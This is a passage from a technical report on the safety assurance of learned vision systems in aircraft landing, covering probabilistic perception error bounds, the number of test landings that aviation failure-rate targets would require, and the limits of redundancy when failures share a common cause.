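Planning can also keep a robot away from states where perception is untested. In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) estimate an upper limit on the perception error that holds with high probability throughout a "trusted domain" near their data. They use this limit to compute how far the robot may stray from a planned path, and their planner looks for paths that stay safe even if the robot strays that far. They tested the method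 in simulation on a car, a quadcopter and a robot arm, and report that planners without these precautions could be unsafe.

Their probability is the chance that the limit itself is right, not the chance that a given output stays within it. If the limit is right, no output in the trusted domain exceeds it, so a longer run adds no risk. But the limit is hard to establish, because finding the largest possible error from a finite sample requires an assumption about the errors between the sampled points.

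### Aviation targets

Civil aviation limits failure rates according to the harm a failure could do. For large passenger aircraft, American and European guidance allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, one hazardous failure in 10 million and one major failure in 100,000. The table, calculated for this report, applies these rates to a vision system that makes one 1,000-step landing per flight hour, and assumes the system may use the whole allowance.

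| Permitted failures | Violation rate per output, by the union bound | Landings without a violation, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 landings | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 1 in 100 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 1 in 10 billion | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 1 in a trillion | 3 billion |

Simulating 3 billion landings in real time, at 230 seconds each, would take about 22,000 years on one simulator or 22 years on a thousand. The result would apply only to simulated images.

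In the landing study, an aircraft that leaves the safe region can abort the approach, so leaving it is not in itself catastrophic. The strictest target applies to an error that nobody notices until it is too late to climb away. Even so, 30 safe landings support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10, and that limit is 10,000 times the target rate for a major failure.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software, because the tests would take far too long. Certification of conventional flight software therefore relies on evidence about how engineers specified, built and checked it, with stricter requirements where a failure would do more harm. A learned observer is hard to certify this way because, although a contract gives it a specification, the evidence that it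 meets the specification is again a count of test results.

Redundancy can reduce the burden only if failures are independent. Suppose two perception systems each make an unnoticed dangerous error in one landing out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, both systems fail together once in 100 million landings. If 1% of one system's errors come from a cause, such as glare, that also makes the other fail, both fail together about once in a million landings. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem for separately written versions of a program, noting that tests cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates either.
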